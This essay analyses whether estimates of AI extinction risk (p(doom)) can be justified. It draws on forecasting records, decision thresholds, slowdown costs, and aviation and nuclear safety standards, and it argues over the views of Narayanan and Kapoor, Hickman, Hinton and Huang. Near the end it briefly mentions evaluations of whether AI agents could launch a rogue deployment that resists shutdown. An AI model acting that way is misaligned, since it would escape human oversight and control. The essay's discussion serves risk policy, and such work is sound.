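Forecasters call the set of past cases behind an estimate its reference class. Choosing one always takes some judgement, even for car accidents, where Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on the data. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or to lose control of it.

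The blogger titotal reaches a similar conclusion in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. That estimate would be based on data, but the data describe today's technology, so it may not be reliable for the later technology people are worried about.

Molly Hickman (2024), in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that forecasters often do useful work without a clear reference class. She worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, so she has a professional interest in the answer. Her best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters collectively gave an invasion a 34 percent chance. That rose to 45 percent on 28 January and 70 percent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not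 invade. The invasion began on 24 February.

The Ukraine example shows that the lack of a clear reference class is not a good enough reason to ignore a forecast. But Russia had invaded Ukraine before, forecasters could follow the news about its army, and everyone knew the answer within three months. Forecasters of extinction by AI have much less precedent and current evidence to use, and much less prospect of a quick answer. The first premise holds, but as a matter of degree, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede.

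Their second premise also has an exception. Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will end a civilisation, even though nobody has ever seen this happen. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to how often large ones happen. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Both steps work because asteroids and dust follow known physical laws.

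AI risk depends on technical progress, companies and governments, and no laws describe these the way physics describes an asteroid's path. Carlsmith breaks the risk into a chain of premises, but every percentage in it is his own judgement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers, finds no standard method for calculating p(doom). Carlsmith's chain can help two people find where they disagree, but it doesn't give a minister a number as well-founded as an asteroid estimate.

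### Whether anyone can check a judgement

With no past cases or theory, people have to rely on judgement. In the 2022 tournament, even after months of discussion, the estimates of an AI expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th differed by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found stories instead of models. In one, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity.

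The essay argues that forecasters' records, which might otherwise show whose judgement to trust, can't reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. In its example, two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too unless it is below 1 percent, in which case G reports 1 percent. If their questions covered all probabilities evenly, they would have to answer about a hundred million before F was 95 percent likely to have the better logarithmic score.

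That number is so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 would be enough. They would need even fewer if all the questions were about rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events, another gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of them happens. The first forecaster gave this result a probability of 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, and the second gave it almost 100 percent, so the result favours the second by about 20 to 1.

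People can detect exaggerated tail risks if they collect enough rare events, so the essay's third premise is overstated as mathematics. It still holds for human extinction, where they can't collect such events. A forecaster who was right about 300 unlikely floods and bank failures has shown a general habit of mind, but extending that to superintelligence would take a further argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that anyone who relies on these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. That advice now looks wrong for forecasts of the speed of AI progress, where the superforecasters were further off. Nothing has happened since 2024 that could show whether it is right about extinction.

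### Deciding without a number

A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do about AI. If it leaves development alone, it is acting as if the danger were too small, or the remedies too poor, to justify interfering. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of possible risks and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk.

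Hickman asks how much the writers think restrictions would raise the risk, and what range of risks they have in mind. Aryeh Englander, who commented on the essay, asks how they can be so confident about the effect of restrictions if nobody can forecast the risk. He adds that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high. The essay's answer is that whoever wants to restrict freedom carries the burden of proof. That may settle who has to produce evidence, but it doesn't support the claim that restrictions would raise the risk.

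People who avoid numbers also tend to replace them with words that mean different things to different people. Hickman mentions an exercise in which 23 NATO officers gave widely varying probabilities for the same everyday phrases about likelihood. Numbers don't entirely prevent this confusion. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her p(doom) of 15 percent as techno-optimistic, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it was about a thousand times too high for that label. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, they might not have noticed that they disagreed with her.

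Numbers also make it possible to check whether estimates are consistent, as an example in Hickman's post unintentionally shows. A sceptic puts the extinction risk at one in a million and gives a 1 percent chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which would raise the sceptic's estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to the overall risk, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. A sceptic who would move only to one in 100,000 would be consistent. Nobody could have found the mistake if Hickman had written "very unlikely" and "more worrying" instead of giving numbers.

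The objection to numbers without a method also applies to reassuring numbers. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, observes that Huang is making a point about evidence when he says that extinction warnings have no basis in science. Putting the chance at zero is a different claim, and he has shown no past cases, theory or forecasting record to support it. According to Soha's Vietnamese report *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế*, he supported his doubts by listing alarming predictions that failed to come true on time, including the replacement of radiologists. Those failures are a reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't show that the risk is zero.

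Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument should therefore say that the probability is unknown. The fact that nobody can justify an estimate of 10 percent does not show that the true figure is close to zero.

### What a wild guess is good for

Hinton puts the probability at 10 to 20 percent, but agrees that such numbers have no method behind them. In the August 2026 interview that Scribner quotes, he said of people who estimate these probabilities, "They're just giving you their gut feeling." That applies to his own estimate too, which he had called a wild guess in 2025.

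Geoffrey Hinton's remarks show that guesses vary in how much information they contain. When an interviewer asked in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", which excludes nothing (transcribed in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*). In 2025 he said the chance of AI taking control was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", as quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. That range is still huge, but it treats a risk near zero or near certainty as very unlikely.

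In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that it would be "very foolish" to assume an extinction risk as low as 1 percent and that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. These statements are compatible, since someone who doesn't know whether a gun is loaded can still call it foolish to assume that it isn't. Hinton's reason is that people have never created beings that may soon be smarter than they are. That is a good reason not to assume safety, but a weaker reason to prefer an estimate of 10 percent to one of 2 percent.

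A guess like this is most useful for what it excludes, and Hinton's wide range may be easier to defend than his narrow one.

### Ranges instead of points

Imprecise probability expresses vagueness formally by replacing a single figure with a lower and an upper bound. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an event at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips and at most as likely as one head in one flip, which is a range of 25 to 50 percent. The paper also recommends describing the evidence behind any estimate and how strong that evidence is.

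Reporting a range distinguishes two kinds of "10 percent". An insurer with records of a million drivers might put the chance of an accident at 9.9 to 10.1 percent, while someone with only general arguments about superintelligence might put the chance of extinction at 0.1 to 30 percent. If both report only 10 percent, a reader can't tell that new evidence would barely change the first estimate but might change the second a lot.

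The main difficulty comes when somebody has to act. Suppose a precaution is justified only if the risk exceeds 1 percent. A range of 3 to 25 percent supports the precaution, and one of 0.01 to 0.5 percent counts against it. A range of 0.1 to 20 percent doesn't settle the matter, and most ranges that honestly reflect the uncertainty about extinction by AI are probably similar.

People have proposed extra rules for acting on a range of probabilities, but each has a drawback. If policymakers act on the upper bound, anyone who is unsure enough can justify any precaution. If they act on the lower bound, ignorance can always justify doing nothing. Choosing a point in between brings back the single number that the range was meant to replace.

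Another approach is to assign probabilities to several possible levels of risk. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, but argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. For example, someone might be 90 percent sure that the risk is 0.1 percent and 10 percent sure that it is 30 percent. The average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 30, or about 3.1 percent, even though this person thinks the risk is very probably far lower.

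If she has to decide today, once and for all, the average is still the right number to compare with the cost. The spread matters if she can wait. A year of research that showed which of the two cases she was in would be worth a great deal, because the right policies for 0.1 and 30 percent are very different. (Waiting is also a choice, of course, and in the worse case it may be a dangerous one.)

### When different estimates call for the same act

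A policymaker may not need to know the probability, only whether it lies above or below the level at which a precaution becomes worthwhile. That level is called a decision threshold. If a precaution costs C per person, removes a fraction r of the risk, and each life is worth V, it pays for itself when the risk is higher than

C / (r × V).

American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). A precaution that halves the risk and costs $50,000 a person is therefore worth its cost only if the risk exceeds a threshold of 50,000 / (0.5 × 10,000,000), or 1 percent. The table shows the results at different costs for three people who put the risk at 0.4, 3 and 25 percent.

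| Cost per person | Threshold | At 0.4% | At 3% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.01% | Act | Act | Act |
| $5,000 | 0.1% | Act | Act | Act |
| $50,000 | 1% | Don't act | Act | Act |
| $500,000 | 10% | Don't act | Don't act | Act |

At a cost of $50,000, the people who put the risk at 3 and 25 percent want the same thing, even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight. Only their disagreement with the person at 0.4 percent affects the decision. A commenter on Hanania's article made the same point about 2 and 17 percent, which he thought called for very similar policies. At $500,000, the disagreement between 3 and 25 percent matters again because the threshold now lies between them.

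A precaution's threshold rises if it is less effective, just as it does if it costs more. If the $50,000 measure removed only a twentieth of the risk, its threshold would also be 10 percent. If a measure would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions on development would, no estimate is high enough to justify it. Much of the public argument about p(doom) would be more useful if it were about r, the share of the risk that a measure would remove.

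Another reader of their essay doubts that r has a clear meaning for AI. Scientists can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such starting point, because companies make their systems more controllable in the normal course of business. That makes it hard to say what a law would add, but the question still has meaning, because a government can compare what companies would do with and without the law.

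Jones's results suggest that even a low risk of extinction would justify spending on safety research. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year would be justified in most of the cases he examined, even without counting future generations. For the United States, that is about $300 billion a year, according to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, or roughly $9,000 per American over ten years. If the money halved the risk, the spending would be justified at any risk above about 0.2 percent, which is below even the superforecasters' median for 2100. If it removed a twentieth of the risk, the threshold would be 1.8 percent.

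Nobody knows which of these is closer, since it is unclear what so much money would buy. Jones found that large spending would be a mistake if the risk is low, or if it is high and nothing can be done about it. DT Next also cites an estimate that the world had been spending only a little over $100 million a year on existential risk from AI. That figure comes from grant databases, so it probably misses much of what the companies themselves spend.

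For comparison, Jones calculates that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Not everyone thinks that was wise, but it shows that a risk of less than 1 percent can lead a government to do something very expensive.

If the loss from extinction includes every person who might ever live, V becomes so large that any probability above zero justifies any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor identify this weakness by comparing thresholds to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes belief in God worthwhile. The table avoids the problem by counting only people alive today. A reader who thinks future generations matter should use lower thresholds, but needs to explain how low they can go.

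### What a slowdown would cost

The most expensive precaution under discussion is a slower pace of AI development, which Amodei called for on 12 September 2026. Its opponents point to the economic costs. AI-related spending accounts for about half of US economic growth by some estimates, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. The S&P 500 has gained nearly $33 trillion in value since late 2022, mostly from firms that depend on AI, and ordinary savers own many of those shares.

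President Trump argued that only China would be happy about a slowdown. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* reports that he repeated the point by telephone to Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and that Huang told him he was right. In January, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*, Huang had also argued that talk of the end of the world was frightening people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful.

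These arguments affect different terms in the formula. Lost growth raises C. The argument about China mainly lowers r, because a pause that only one country observes might just change who builds the dangerous system. If Huang is right about investment, warnings could make r negative. Each claim needs its own evidence, and an opponent of a slowdown can make any of them without believing the risk is zero.

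Delaying AI could also cause deaths, if AI would otherwise cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year pause postponed treatments that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, six million more people would die, or 0.075 percent of humanity. To save lives on balance, the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. A ten-year pause would have to lower it by more than 0.75 points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.4 percent should therefore reject the ten-year pause even if it eliminated the risk, while someone who puts it at 25 percent might accept it.

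Supporters of a slowdown say its costs are smaller than these arguments imply. Amodei's proposal would not stop companies from training models, and he has said that businesses might be using only 5 to 10 percent of the potential value of existing AI, according to UDN's *AI發展太快？*. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* similarly argues that present systems could drive years of growth during a pause. Amodei has a reason to make this claim because he sells those systems, but economists can test it without resolving the dispute over extinction risk.

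*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how high a p(doom) a well-meaning planner should tolerate in exchange for faster growth. It does not predict the true probability, which is so uncertain. How much risk to tolerate is a better question for governments, because to answer it they must state what they are willing to risk. They would still need some idea of whether the real risk is above or below that level.

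### What regulators ask of aircraft and reactors

Huang called AI safety "an engineering problem" at a Salesforce conference in September, according to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026). Engineers in some other industries have to provide much more evidence than he has given for his estimate of zero risk. Regulators expect an airliner's maker to demonstrate that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which by convention means a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight.

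Like an estimate of AI extinction risk, the estimated failure rate of a new aircraft model is a forecast of something that has never happened, because no company could fly the model for billions of hours first. The difference is that engineers calculate the rate by testing parts, counting failures and combining the results. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. An inspector can check the tests and ask what might disable both systems at once. If 1 percent of failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in ten million hours, which is a thousand times more often.

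An estimate made with a tested method can still be badly wrong, but people can find out why and correct it. In 1989, fragments from a broken engine cut all three hydraulic systems of a United Airlines jet over Iowa, a failure that had been judged extremely unlikely. Estimates of nuclear risk can also be checked. American regulators use a benchmark of about one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of running a reactor. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 years in total, and at least five have suffered severe core damage. The comparison is rough because the designs differ, but critics can use it to check the calculations.

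Estimates of extinction risk don't allow this kind of inspection. *Dark Speculation* (2025) explains that in established fields such as drug and workplace safety, analysts can usually list what might go wrong and give each event a probability. With frontier AI, they may not be able to imagine all the events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that studies of AI catastrophe mostly handle uncertainty by telling several stories instead of building explicit models, which makes the studies hard to use for setting thresholds or choosing between policies.

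Aircraft rules also differ from Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal in who bears the burden of proof. The maker must show that an airliner is safe before it carries passengers, so ignorance about the risk counts against the company. Narayanan and Kapoor reverse this by placing the burden on whoever wants to restrict development. They appeal to the freedom of people who want to build and use AI. But people who never agreed to the risk could reasonably reject it too, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't explain why those people's objection should count for less.

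According to UDN, Huang would leave the decision to companies, which he thinks should pause if they feel they are losing control. But he accepts independent tests of known faults, and Soha reports that he compared them to financial audits. AI companies already publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards. Dina describes these thresholds as tools for working under uncertainty.

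A government could write such a test into law without adopting anyone's p(doom). For example, it could require a pause if independent evaluators found that AI agents could start a rogue deployment that people could not easily shut down. METR tested agents in early 2026 and found that they could not yet do this. Hickman thinks extinction forecasts are useful largely for identifying such warning signs, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of comparable milestones. Legislators would still have to decide how much danger to accept before the rule applied, which would require at least a rough opinion about what happens after people lose control.
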